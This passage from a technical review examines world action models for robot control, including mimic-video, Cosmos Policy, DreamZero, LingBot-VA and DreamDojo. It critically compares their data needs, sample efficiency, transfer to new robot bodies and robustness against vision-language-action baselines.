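The argument has two weak points. First, the generator has to make correct predictions about this particular robot, which usually requires some video of it. Second, a policy that learns inverse dynamics from one task's demonstrations may learn it only for that task's movements, as Yu and colleagues found when new tasks required a different grasp.

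### mimic-video: a frozen video model and a small decoder

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues built a policy based on this argument. They started from Cosmos-Predict2, the generator behind Cosmos Policy, and used it to predict the next 56 frames, or about 11 seconds, from five past frames. They first trained the generator on video of the robot, without actions, adapting it only through small add-on matrices (LoRA). They then froze it and trained an action decoder of about 500 million parameters from random weights.

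For each training example in the second stage, the program mixes noise into the recorded future frames and runs the frozen generator on the result. The decoder reads the generator's internal features at its 19th layer, together with the robot's state, and learns by flow matching to output the next three seconds of commands. Frames and actions get separate noise levels, so the decoder learns to work from future frames that range from nearly clean to pure noise.

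When the robot acts, the future frames don't exist yet, so the program starts from noise. It could first denoise this into a finished clip, but on average the robot did best when the generator ran only once, on pure noise. Simple-WAM later used the same shortcut. On recorded video, however, the decoder recovered commands most accurately when the frames were partly noisy, at about t = 0.6. Pai and colleagues suspect that finished clips contain small errors that were absent from the decoder's training data, and that noise hides them. They also suggest that the generator's features become less informative near t = 1, when it has almost nothing left to change.

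They then gave the decoder recorded video of an expert completing the task instead of the generator's forecast. Success was nearly perfect, whether or not the generator had trained on robot video. Success was lower with the generator's own forecasts, and training the generator on robot video raised it. The decoder can therefore follow a good plan, and forecast quality limits success, as it usually did for DreamZero. The test is generous, though, because video of an expert's successful run shows the decoder the solution.

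### Where the factor of ten comes from

Pai and colleagues claim that their method, mimic-video, is ten times as sample-efficient as a VLA. They built this VLA themselves in the style of π0.5, starting from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It uses the same action decoder and robot data as mimic-video, and only one camera view. Neither model's pretraining included robot data. They first trained the VLA's backbone to output robot actions as tokens, then trained the decoder on the backbone's features.

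The data came from three LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks and 50 demonstrations per task, or about 1,500 demonstrations in all. The researchers trained both decoders on all of the data, then on 50%, 10% and 2% of it. With 10%, or five demonstrations per task, mimic-video's decoder matched the best result the VLA reached with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time.

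| Test (success in percent) | VLA with the same decoder | mimic-video |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, three suites, all demonstrations | 85.9 | 93.9 |
| SIMPLER, four simulated tasks | 35.4 | 46.9 |
| Real robot, package onto a conveyor belt | 60.7 | 92.6 |
| Real robot, measuring tape into a box | 22.2 | 72.2 |

The comparison uses the same decoder, data and camera for both backbones, so it is a fair test of two ways to prepare them: training on web video and then robot video, or on web images and text and then robot actions. Few other comparisons between video models and VLAs are this closely matched. This comparison is less informative about how many demonstrations a laboratory would have to record.

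Pai and colleagues describe reducing the training data only for the decoders. If the generator had already trained on video of all 50 demonstrations of a task, the method reduces only the number of action labels it needs. An operator who records a demonstration gets the video and the labels together, so needing fewer labels saves no work unless the video comes from somewhere else. A decisive test would train both the generator and the decoder on only five demonstrations per task.

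The ratio of ten is also coarse, because it compares how much data mimic-video and the VLA need to reach the VLA's best performance, and the researchers tried only four dataset sizes. If the VLA had come close to its best performance with half the data, the ratio would be nearer five. Mimic-video also needs more computing power. Each training step takes about 3.8 quadrillion operations, about 70 times as many as the VLA's 55 trillion. Pai and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile because skilled operators are harder to find than chips.

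OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with robot pretraining, averaged 96.9% on the same three suites, three points above mimic-video. On SIMPLER, which recreates a real robot's test scenes in simulation, the scores are consistent with 24 runs per task, which would make mimic-video's lead 11 runs out of 96. Choosing the best noise level for each task raised mimic-video's score to 56.3%, but the researchers chose those levels on the test tasks.

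The most impressive results come from a real robot with two arms and 16-joint hands, which often hid the object from the camera. A smaller policy with extra wrist cameras scored 74.1% and 42.6% on the two tasks, well below mimic-video with its single view. The decoders trained on 512 demonstrations for the package (1 hour 33 minutes) and 480 for the tape (2 hours 14 minutes). These are many demonstrations, though they total only a few hours, and the generator had already trained on 200 hours of robot video.

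### Cosmos Policy on 185 demonstrations

*Cosmos Policy*, unlike mimic-video, has no separate decoder and no earlier training stage on robot data. For its real-robot tests, the researchers recorded 185 demonstrations with a two-armed ALOHA robot and trained one policy on four tasks. They trained π0.5 on the same demonstrations with the same compute, 48 hours on eight H100 GPUs. π0.5 had already been trained on large collections of robot actions, while Cosmos Policy had not been trained on any.

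The scores below are the average percentage of each task that the robot completed. "Changed" conditions include a shirt in a new colour, a smaller bowl and a fuller bag.

| Task | Demonstrations | Familiar: π0.5 | Familiar: Cosmos Policy | Changed: π0.5 | Changed: Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a named object on a plate | 80 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 15 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
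| Collect candies in a bowl | 45 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 74.0 |
| Put a candy in a ziploc bag | 45 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | | 87.8 | 96.3 | 92.5 | 89.3 |

Cosmos Policy and π0.5 both learned to fold a shirt from 15 demonstrations. The test shows that pretraining on web video can replace robot pretraining on these tasks, but not that a video backbone needs fewer demonstrations than a VLA with robot pretraining. Cosmos Policy was clearly better at the ziploc bag task under familiar conditions. π0.5 was slightly ahead under changed conditions, but only because of the candy bowl task, on which each model had just ten runs.

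On the shirt task, Diffusion Policy, a much smaller model trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, scored 23.5 across familiar and changed conditions combined. Cosmos Policy scored 80.8 even when it started from random weights. Its size and training method may therefore matter more here than its pretraining on web data, though this comparison covers only one task.

In simulation, *Cosmos Policy* uses the RoboCasa kitchen benchmark, whose tests always involve new objects and sometimes new kitchen styles. With 50 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded 67.1% of the time. The best earlier methods reached 66.4% with 300, but most of those demonstrations must have been synthetic. RoboCasa supplies only 50 human demonstrations per task, plus 1,000 that a program called MimicGen generates from human ones. The human work may therefore have been about the same, despite the sixfold difference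 in demonstrations. The only other method in the comparison that used 50 demonstrations scored 50.0%. DREAMFREE has since reached 71.7% with 50.

Most of the gain on RoboCasa came from training the policy to predict the future. The researchers removed the extra training targets one after another. Success fell from 67.1% to 64.0% without the examples that teach the model to predict outcomes and judge their value. It fell to 62.5% when the policy also stopped predicting the value of its own actions, and to 44.4% when it stopped predicting future images and robot states as well. The corresponding loss on LIBERO was only 1.5 points. Prediction probably helps more on RoboCasa because the test objects are new and the tasks are harder.

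The researchers also trained a second copy of the model on 648 recordings of the robot's own attempts, most of them left over from testing Cosmos Policy and its rivals. The original copy proposed eight action chunks, the second predicted the result and value of each, and the robot carried out the best one. When the robot started from difficult positions, this raised its average score on the two candy tasks by 12.5 points. The method needed no new demonstrations, but it required three and a half times as many recordings as the original training, and each decision took 4.9 seconds on eight GPUs.

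### The data behind each small number

Reports of learning "from 50 demonstrations" or "from one hour" usually count only the data for the final task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, also list the robot data used in earlier training for ten models. (This Huawei-led team is separate from the one that built LingBot-VA 2.0.) The table gives their figures for five models, including the policy from Genie Envisioner, a robotics platform built on a small video generator. The row for mimic-video comes from Pai and colleagues. None of the figures include the web data used to train the backbones.

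| Model | Type | Robot data before the task | Data for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | none | 185 demonstrations (four tasks) |
| mimic-video | video model with decoder | 200 hours, video only | 1.5 to 2.2 hours |
| DreamZero | WAM | 500 hours | 12 to 40 hours |
| Genie Envisioner's policy | WAM | 3,000 hours | 1 hour |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 16,000 hours | 50 demonstrations |
| π0 | VLA | over 10,000 hours | 5 to 100 hours |

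The figures for Cosmos Policy and DreamZero match those in the models' own papers, and Kadam and Parsa also give about 10,000 hours for π0. However, the 185 demonstrations cover only the real robot. Zhang and colleagues also report that Cosmos Policy succeeded 82.2% of the time on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The version they tested appears to have been trained on LIBERO, which contains about 2,000 demonstrations.

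LingBot-VA shows how little the last column can mean. At 22 seconds each, the length of the short teleoperated recordings described earlier, 50 demonstrations last about 18 minutes. The total is still 16,000 hours, and the task's own data makes up about one part in 50,000 of it. Cosmos Policy's total can be estimated from the time limits on its test runs, which were 14, 64, 44 and 44 seconds for the four tasks. If the demonstrations were about that long, they add up to

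80 × 14 + 15 × 64 + 45 × 44 + 45 × 44 = 6,040 seconds,

or 1.7 hours. LingBot-VA trained on more than 9,000 times as much robot data.

A laboratory that downloads the finished LingBot-VA needs only the 50 demonstrations, but anyone asking whether web video can replace robot data has to count the 16,000 hours too. Zhang and colleagues describe simple training as a key advantage of WAMs over VLAs and cite Cosmos Policy as an example. But their overview of five WAMs lists it as the only one that needs no general training on robot data before the final task.

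### Varied or repeated recordings

Covering more tasks in a fixed number of recording hours leaves less time to repeat each one. Most robot datasets favor repetition, but Ye and colleagues designed DreamZero's data to avoid it. They recorded in 22 real places, including homes, supermarkets, offices and restaurants. Each day, operators received a printed list of tasks, such as tidying a table or hanging up clothes, and did three in a row for each recording. The team removed a task from the list once it had appeared in 50 recordings, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. The resulting dataset has about 7,200 recordings, with an average of 42 small steps each.

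To find out whether variety helped, the researchers trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on a second 500-hour dataset, which covered 70 tasks for about seven hours each, with many repetitions and similar object positions. Both versions then attempted the three easy tasks used to compare backbone sizes, in places and with objects absent from their training data. The model trained on varied data made 50% task progress (standard error 6.3 points), and the one trained on repetitive data made 33% (4.2 points). The difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

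Ye and colleagues explain the result using the argument for video backbones. They reason that if robot data mainly has to teach inverse dynamics, it should contain many different movements in many settings. Yu and colleagues' inverse model improved greatly with varied movements, which fits this explanation.

But the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. Two VLAs of matching size made no progress after training on the varied data, but the researchers don't report a VLA trained on the repetitive data. Without that result, it's unclear whether variety helps WAMs in particular or any robot policy that has to work somewhere new. The test also favours variety by design, and training on the repetitive data might have worked better for familiar objects in familiar positions.

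### Fine-tuning on longer tasks

After this general training, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero further on three tasks: folding a shirt (33 hours of demonstrations), packing ten pieces of fruit into a bag (12 hours) and clearing a table (40 hours). They compared it with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, NVIDIA's own VLA, each in one version with thousands of hours of earlier robot training and one with none. All the models trained on DreamZero's 500 hours and then on the task, and were tested in a location that the demonstrations didn't cover.

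DreamZero performed about as well as the best VLAs on the shirt and table tasks and clearly better on the fruit task, for an average lead of 10 points in task progress. The fruit task had the fewest demonstrations, so the result fits the argument that video backbones help most when robot data is scarce. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one task out of three and each score is based on ten runs. The VLAs without earlier robot training often failed to grasp the objects. On these tasks, thousands of hours of robot data helped a VLA about as much as a large video backbone helped DreamZero. The backbones also differ in size, so some of DreamZero's strength may come from scale.

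None of the three tasks had a dataset as small as mimic-video's 1.5 hours or Simple-WAM's ten demonstrations per task on LIBERO. DreamZero's claim that it adapts to a new robot from 30 minutes of recordings concerns a different problem, which the next section covers.

Longer tasks need far more data still. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition with 100 simulated household chores. The chores take a person almost six minutes each on average, and many involve moving between rooms and handling several objects in the right order. The organisers supplied 20,000 demonstrations, 200 per chore, with a total length of about 1,950 hours, or close to 20 hours per chore.

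The team trained the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 on all of the data, which took about 7,100 GPU-hours. They gave the policy two seconds of visual history and a separate network that estimates how far the chore has progressed. They also trained small add-on matrices for picking, placing, opening and closing. Each was trained on examples of that skill from many chores, so examples from other chores could help where a chore had few good examples of, say, opening a cupboard. The system came second. It completed 41.2% of the chores in the official test, and its average score for partial completion was 0.615 out of 1.

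That is much better than the previous year's competition winner, a system built on π0.5, which scored 0.260 for partial completion with the same number of demonstrations per chore. But the chores were different, and He and colleagues added so much around the backbone that the gain can't be credited to Cosmos 3 alone. They say their comparisons don't isolate the contribution of every component.

The 41% here is lower than the scores above 90% on short tasks partly because the robot must succeed at every step of a longer chore. A robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 91.5% of the time finishes the whole chore 41% of the time. At 97.2% per step, Simple-WAM's success rate on LIBERO with ten demonstrations per task, it would still finish only 75% of the time. Real chores are harder than this calculation implies, because a clumsy first step can leave an object where the robot can't reach it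 in the next step, and demonstrations by skilled operators rarely show how to recover.

He and colleagues also describe a competing system in which a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, controls the robot using knowledge prepared from demonstrations. Its developers tested it once on each of the 100 chores, and it completed 37%. It used more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes of computing time per chore.

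## Learning from video without recorded actions and moving to a new robot

A person can film a household task in ten seconds without a robot. The clip contains no robot commands, but a world action model can still train on it, because predicting video does not require them.

### Training with the action loss switched off

A WAM's training loss has one part for the frames and one for the actions. For a clip without recorded actions, the program drops the second part:

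L = L_video + m · L_action

The value of m is 1 for a clip with actions and 0 for one without. In the earlier example, the network's squared error was 0.09 on a frame number and 0.04 on the gripper's action. A robot recording with those errors adds 0.13 to the loss, while an action-free clip with the same frame error adds only 0.09 and gives no information about the action.

Learning from action-free video relies on splitting the model into video prediction and inverse dynamics. The clips teach the model what should happen next, and the robot's own recordings have already taught it which commands produce similar movements. But the part that predicts actions must have access to the forecast. Simple-WAM and DREAMFREE learned tasks from action-free video where Fast-WAM did not.

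Ye and colleagues tested whether DreamZero could learn from video without recorded actions, using nine tasks absent from its robot data, such as untying shoelaces, ironing and shaking hands. They recorded eight runs of each task with the two-armed YAM robot (20 minutes in total) and eight with people filming from their own viewpoint (12 minutes). They then trained the AgiBot G1 version of DreamZero for 10,000 more steps on an even mix of these clips and the original AgiBot recordings. They used only the video loss for the new clips, and both the video and action losses for the AgiBot recordings. The AgiBot then attempted the nine tasks.

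| Version of DreamZero | Task progress | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3% | 7.6 points |
| With 12 minutes of human video | 54.3% | 10.4 points |
| With 20 minutes of YAM video | 55.4% | 9.5 points |

The ranges within one standard error are 30.7% to 45.9% for the original, 43.9% to 64.7% with human video and 45.9% to 64.9% with YAM video. The gains of 16 and 17 points have standard errors of about 13 and 12 points, so if the clips made no difference, gaps at least this large would still occur by chance roughly one time in five or six. The evidence may be a little stronger, because all three versions attempted the same tasks and some of the spread probably comes from differences in task difficulty. Ye and colleagues suggest that the YAM clips helped most because that robot resembles the AgiBot, but the one-point difference between YAM and human video is too small to support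 this.

The experiment also lacks a version trained for the extra 10,000 steps on AgiBot recordings alone, so longer training may explain part of the gain. The model had trained on eight video clips of each of the nine "unseen" tasks, though without recorded actions. The experiment therefore tests whether video can replace action labels for a task someone has filmed. Ye and colleagues leave to future work whether thousands of hours of general human video would prepare a robot for tasks nobody has filmed.

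Other groups keep the human's movements as labels. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) trains a model on pairs of human recordings of the same task. Given one person's video and actions as an example, the model learns to predict what the other person does. After further training on robot data, it can use a human demonstration as the example for a robot. This approach requires measuring or estimating the hand movements.

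### Latent actions

Switching off a loss is not enough for a forward dynamics model, which takes the action as an input. Trained on bare video, it learns what usually happens next and not what a particular movement causes. Many groups therefore compute a latent action from the frames, as LingBot-VA 2.0 does, to stand in for the missing command. In DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues do it in five steps:

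1. An encoder takes two consecutive frames, o and o′, and outputs a code ℓ of 32 numbers.
2. A decoder takes o and ℓ and tries to rebuild o′. The two networks train together on the error in the rebuilt frame, plus a small penalty that keeps the codes near a standard bell curve.
3. The trained encoder gives every pair of neighbouring frames in the video collection a code.
4. The world model trains on the video, with the codes as its action input.
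5. Engineers replace the first layer of the network that takes in actions with a new one that fits the robot's real commands, then fine-tune all the weights on recordings from that robot.

As in LingBot-VA 2.0, the code is too small to hold a copy of the next frame, so it has to represent what changed. Here it has 32 numbers, while a 320 by 240 pixel frame with three colour channels has 230,400.

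DreamDojo's pretraining used 44,711 hours of first-person video of people's activities, nearly all of it crowdsourced for the project. To test the value of the codes, Gao and colleagues compared four versions of the model, three pretrained on human data in different ways and one given no human data. They then fine-tuned all four on recordings from a Fourier GR-1 humanoid and measured how closely the predicted frames matched real ones when the robot handled unfamiliar objects. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better.

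| Pretraining on human video | Test based on laboratory recordings | Test based on EgoDex, a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video only | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions delivered 88% of the gain from measured hand movements on the first test and 75% on the second, without needing gloves or headsets to record movement. But the whole gain is small, since an extra 0.4 decibels means about 9% less squared error per pixel. Going from 55 hours of laboratory video to the full collection also added little, raising scores by 0.10 to 0.15 decibels across four tests with the same number of training steps. The benefit of human video was more noticeable to people. Twelve volunteers compared pairs of clips set in new surroundings and preferred the finished 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo to a model trained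 without the human video about 63% of the time, both for physics and for following the robot's actions.

Liu and Shorinwa (2026), in *CLAP*, use latent actions as the first half of a curriculum. Their model trains on human and robot video with latent actions, then receives a new action input that takes the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and continues on labelled recordings. Those seven numbers suit any one-armed robot with a gripper, so the finished model needs no adapter for the robots in its training data. (An unrelated method has the same name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, learn a vocabulary of actions from robot recordings first and then match the changes in human video to it, in order to train a VLA.)

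On held-out DROID recordings, Liu and Shorinwa's curriculum scored 19.14 decibels. The same model trained on gripper poses from the start scored 18.84, and Ctrl-World, which trained on DROID alone, scored 18.93. With about 100 test recordings, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.27, so the three are effectively tied. On Bridge, a dataset from a smaller arm, a model trained only on that arm scored 2 decibels higher. A model that covers several robots and matches a specialist on one of them is useful, but these results provide little evidence about the effect of human video, which made up 2.5% of the video model's training mixture.

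Liu and Shorinwa also conditioned a video model on codes from DreamDojo's encoder, which they describe as trained only on human video. The DROID score dropped sharply to 12.45 decibels, and they conclude that robot video is essential. But Gao and colleagues, who built the encoder, report that they also trained it on footage of four robots. None of the four was DROID's Franka arm, so an unfamiliar robot and camera setup may explain the drop equally well.

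Codes learned from pixels can also pick up the wrong information, such as a change of lighting or camera movement. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding a loss that requires the code to predict the recorded movement of the hand or gripper too. They tested it on video of people, a two-armed AgiBot and DROID's single arm. Without the loss, the codes for DROID formed a separate cluster, probably because DROID's cameras stand beside the robot while the others film from the head. Applying a code from a person's video to a robot also produced clips with duplicate hands and floating objects. With the loss, one code moved a human hand and a robot gripper in the same direction.

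They then moved this model, LAC-WM, to a simulated robot it had never trained on, a pair of Franka arms with multi-fingered hands, using 7,265 recordings. The world model chose among movements proposed by a VLA. Success was 22%, compared with 15% for a world model pretrained directly on recorded actions and 17% for averaging the VLA's proposals. The paper describes the seven-point gap between the two world models as a 46.7% improvement, which is correct as a ratio. Pretraining on more bodies made LAC-WM better and the rival world model worse. This trend may matter more than the success rates, because it suggests that a shared format for actions is what lets a model benefit from combining data from different robots. However, every pretraining dataset had motion labels, so these results are not evidence about unlabelled video.

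### Training the action expert on video

Latent actions require an extra model, and their codes must later be linked to robot commands. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* introduces NAVA-WAM, which avoids these codes by training the action expert directly on video without recorded actions.

In the first stage, the video transformer is frozen. The action expert receives pure noise in place of actions, and its tokens exchange information with a clean frame and a noisy version of the next one. The only loss is the error in predicting that next frame. Since the video transformer can't change, the error falls only if the expert supplies useful information about how the first frame turns into the second. The expert can't just copy the next frame because it sees only the noisy version. In the second stage, both networks train on demonstrations with both the video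 and action losses. Information no longer flows from actions to video, so the video transformer runs only once per action chunk when the robot acts.

The researchers compared this with other uses of the same kind of video. They trained all the policies on tidy RoboTwin 2.0 scenes and tested them on randomised ones. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Pretraining on action-free video | 10 demonstrations per task | 25 | 50 |
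|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| Visual features only | 58.2 | 60.6 | 68.1 |
| Latent actions | 61.6 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| NAVA-WAM | 66.5 | 72.0 | 73.6 |

NAVA-WAM scored six points higher than no pretraining with ten demonstrations and about four points higher with fifty, so the video helped more when labels were scarce. Latent actions changed the result by between −2.6 and +1.5 points, and pretraining only the visual features lowered it every time. A linear regression explained 33% of the variation in the robot's real actions when it used the NAVA-WAM expert's features, compared with 20% when it used latent actions.

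Two of the three pretraining sources, Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World, are robot datasets with the action labels removed. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can use fewer action labels, but people still had to operate the robots to collect the data. On a real Franka arm, NAVA-WAM succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, DreamZero in 10 and π0.5 in 8. The lead over DreamZero comes from one task, placing a cube to the left of a bowl, where NAVA-WAM succeeded in four of five runs and the other two models in none. NAVA-WAM and DreamZero both succeeded in all ten other runs.

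### Moving to a new robot body

The same command can have different effects on different robot bodies, so a model usually needs some action-labelled data from the new robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, counts the gripper, sensors and control interface as part of the body, so replacing a two-fingered gripper with a hand makes a new robot even if the arm stays the same. The survey also notes that Open X-Embodiment's results show that pooling data from different robots can help, but not that a policy will work on any robot it wasn't trained on.

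Ye and colleagues claim that DreamZero adapts unusually fast to a new robot. They took the model, already trained on 500 hours of AgiBot data, and trained it further on 55 recordings from the YAM robot, about 30 minutes of loosely structured "play" across 11 tasks. These recordings included the robot's actions, unlike the YAM clips in the earlier experiment. They then tested it on variants of pick-and-place that required the robot to follow the wording of the instruction, with objects absent from the recordings, including pumpkins, teddy bears, pens and cup noodles. They report that the policy could still follow instructions and that most failures again came from the predicted video.

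Ye and colleagues give no success rate for this test and no comparison with another model. They did not train plain Wan on the same 55 recordings, so it isn't clear how much the 500 hours on the AgiBot contributed. A VLA with earlier robot training might also have learned the job from 30 minutes of data. The two robots are also similar, since both have two arms with parallel grippers, which are hands with two fingers that open and close in a straight line. Ye and colleagues list this similarity as one likely reason for the success, along with the fact that linking predicted frames to commands takes less data than learning a whole policy. They expect robots with more joints to need more play data, but have not measured how much.

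### Robots the model has never seen

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *XEWorld*. A world model that knows how movement works in general should be able to predict video of a robot it has never trained on. The team rebuilt 25 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator for each of five two-armed robots, keeping the layout, lighting and camera identical so that only the robot differed. They used data from three robots for training and held out the Franka and the Piper.

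Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three published forward dynamics models and a reference model of their own on the three training robots. The table gives the average image error, measured as LPIPS, which compares images by the features a vision network extracts from them. Lower is better, and the brackets show the increase over the error on the training robots.

| Model | Training robots | Franka | Piper |
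|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 0.225 | 0.310 (+38%) | 0.248 (+10%) |
| Ctrl-World | 0.168 | 0.262 (+56%) | 0.185 (+10%) |
| EnerVerse-AC | 0.124 | 0.235 (+90%) | 0.158 (+27%) |
| XEWorld's reference model | 0.056 | 0.180 (+221%) | 0.097 (+73%) |

All four models got worse on both robots. The percentage increases in error exaggerate the differences between models. The reference model has the largest increase mainly because it started with the lowest error, and it is still the most accurate of the four on the Franka.

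The Franka and the Piper differ about equally from the training robots in the space their arms can reach, but the Piper looks much more like them. Chen and colleagues then held out each of the five robots in turn. Image error rose with the difference in appearance (a correlation of 0.81) and less clearly with the difference in reach (0.55). They conclude that current models match visual patterns rather than apply general knowledge of how bodies move. Five robots are very few for comparing two correlations, so the gap between the Franka and the Piper is better evidence.

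Error depended heavily on how the actions were represented. The same joint angles put the gripper in different places on different robots, and a model that has never trained on the Piper has no way to map them to the gripper's position. When Chen and colleagues replaced the angles with optical flow, computed from the robot's known geometry, error fell by 57% on the Piper and 29% on the Franka. Adding a still picture of the new robot cut the error around the robot by only 7% or 8%, and nine views were hardly better than one. Rendering the robot in the correct pose for every frame cut that error by 45% to 50%, but this requires an accurate 3D model of the robot and a calibrated camera.

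### Whether the two findings conflict

DreamZero used 55 recordings of its new robot, while the main results of *XEWorld* come from models that had none. When Chen and colleagues added one recording per task, 25 in all, image error dropped by 30% on the Franka and 32% on the Piper. The two papers agree, at least, that a little data from a new robot helps a lot.

They also measure different things. A policy has to bring the gripper to the right place, and it doesn't matter much if the predicted video gets the colour of the arm wrong. Chen and colleagues checked movement separately by tracking points on the robot and counting how many landed close to their true positions. All four models scored almost as well on the Piper as on the training robots, with the reference model at 0.593 against 0.596. On the Franka, its score fell to 0.456. Movement prediction therefore carried over well to a robot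 that resembled the training robots and badly to one that didn't, and the YAM probably resembles the AgiBot used for training.

Ye and colleagues think their model adapts quickly because it has already learned how the physical world behaves and only has to learn new commands. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that much of this speed comes from the resemblance between the old and new robots. DreamZero's test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the YAM is similar to the AgiBot in both appearance and mechanics.

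XEWorld also measured forgetting, which the DreamZero test did not. After training on the 25 recordings of the Franka, the reference model's error on the UR5, one of its original robots, rose by 69%. This matters to a company that wants one model for a mixed fleet, but not to a laboratory with one robot. An obvious remedy is to mix old recordings into the new training. Ye and colleagues did this in their action-free experiment but did not test whether it prevents forgetting.

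A fair test of fast adaptation would give DreamZero the same 30 minutes of data from a robot with a different shape, such as a single arm or a five-fingered hand. It would measure success rates, include versions that start from plain Wan and from a VLA, and then test the adapted model on the AgiBot again.

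## How these models perform in new places and on new tasks

Developers of world action models expect video pretraining to matter most in situations that the robot's own data doesn't cover. Altered scenes, unfamiliar places and new tasks are three separate tests of that expectation.

### Changed appearance and layout

Simulators give the most precise evidence on altered scenes because they can run thousands of attempts. Zhang and colleagues, a Huawei-led team, compared VLAs and WAMs on LIBERO-Plus and on their own benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which alters the 50 tasks for two-armed robots in RoboTwin 2.0.

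RoboTwin 2.0-Plus changes one condition at a time. The main camera moves up to 15% closer and turns by up to five degrees about each axis. Each arm joint typically starts about six degrees off. The lights are strongly tinted, the table holds between three and 15 irrelevant objects, and blur or fog degrades the images. Some instructions describe the desired outcome instead of naming the action. Each model attempts every task 50 times under each kind of change, which gives 2,500 runs per score and a sampling error of at most two points.

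| Change (success in percent) | LIBERO-Plus: π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus: Cosmos Policy | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 98.5 | 78.4 | 92.1 |
| Camera position | 75.4 | 75.8 | 45.6 | 28.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 77.5 | 63.3 | 27.6 | 36.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.6 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| Lighting | 96.9 | 96.5 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
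| Background | 94.6 | 88.9 | 71.7 | 91.3 |
| Image noise | 89.7 | 92.7 | 64.9 | 80.9 |
| Object layout | 85.7 | 82.2 | 56.8 | 87.9 |
| Published total | 85.7 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 74.2 |

The published total for RoboTwin 2.0-Plus includes runs in unaltered scenes. Over the seven kinds of change alone, LingBot-VA averages 71.6% and π0.5 averages 55.8%. Compared with their own scores in unaltered scenes, LingBot-VA loses 20.5 points and π0.5 loses 22.6, so LingBot-VA already had most of its lead in unaltered scenes. On LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos Policy loses 16.3 points and π0.5 only 11.2. WAMs are therefore not clearly more robust than the best VLA, though they do beat most of the others. Apart from π0.5, the highest-scoring VLA on LIBERO-Plus was ABot-M0 at 80.5%, and most of the rest scored between 43% and 74%.

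LingBot-VA performs well under new lighting, backgrounds, clutter and wording, but it fails most of the time when the camera or the starting pose changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining offers limited benefit when the geometry of a scene changes. Training data could also explain the pattern, because RoboTwin's randomised scenes already vary textures and clutter. The weakness also differs between benchmarks, as LingBot-VA scored 83.0% with changed starting poses on LIBERO-Plus, according to earlier results compiled in the *Faster-WAM* paper by Ma and colleagues at Huawei.

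Cosmos Policy came within 3.5 points of π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus with no robot data beyond the benchmark's own demonstrations. π0.5 had trained on data from several kinds of robot, many rooms and web images. But more hours of robot data alone don't make a VLA robust, since π0 trained on over 10,000 hours and scored 69.4%.

### Why LingBot-VA has two scores on one benchmark

Ma and colleagues list LingBot-VA at 69.5% on LIBERO-Plus, while the team behind the AoE inverse model measured 35.1%. Neither paper explains the difference.

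The two papers probably got different results because they tested different versions of LingBot-VA. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) reports that the checkpoint LingBot-VA's developers released for LIBERO covers only the suite of long tasks. A group that wants results on all four suites has to train its own version, and its training choices can affect robustness far more than ordinary success. The benchmark is unlikely to be the cause. Fast-WAM's published scores on it lie within five points of each other, so a given model can get about the same score when different groups test it.

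Robot pretraining may be one of those choices. On RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VA averages 92.2% when pretrained on 16,000 hours of robot data. A version that starts from plain Wan2.2 scores 80.6% on the clean scenes. The AoE team's version scored 84.9%, closer to the version without the robot data. But the AoE team's version also matched the developers' own 98.5% on ordinary LIBERO, so this explanation remains a guess.

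The software used to run a model can affect its score as much. Zhang and colleagues list π0 at 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus, as reported by the benchmark's creators, and at 69.4% in their own rerun with a different implementation. This 16-point gap for a single model is larger than most of the differences between WAMs and VLAs on the benchmark.

### Unfamiliar places and tasks on real robots

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on the AgiBot in rooms and with objects that were absent from its 500 hours of training recordings. They compared it with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which were trained on the same recordings. Ten of the tasks appeared in the training data, from moving fruit to folding shorts, and ten did not, such as ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces. They tested each model eight times per task, spread over four robots.

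DreamZero made 62.2% task progress on the familiar tasks, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On the unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero made 39.5% and the best VLA made 16.3%. The VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Versions that started from a vision-language model alone made almost no progress on either set of tasks.

These gaps are large even though parts of the design favoured the VLAs. The VLAs' earlier training may have included some of the "unseen" tasks. They also earned partial credit for reaching towards an object and trying to grasp it, which they often did regardless of the instruction. Ye and colleagues interpret this behaviour as overfitting to pick-and-place, the movement that dominates robot data.

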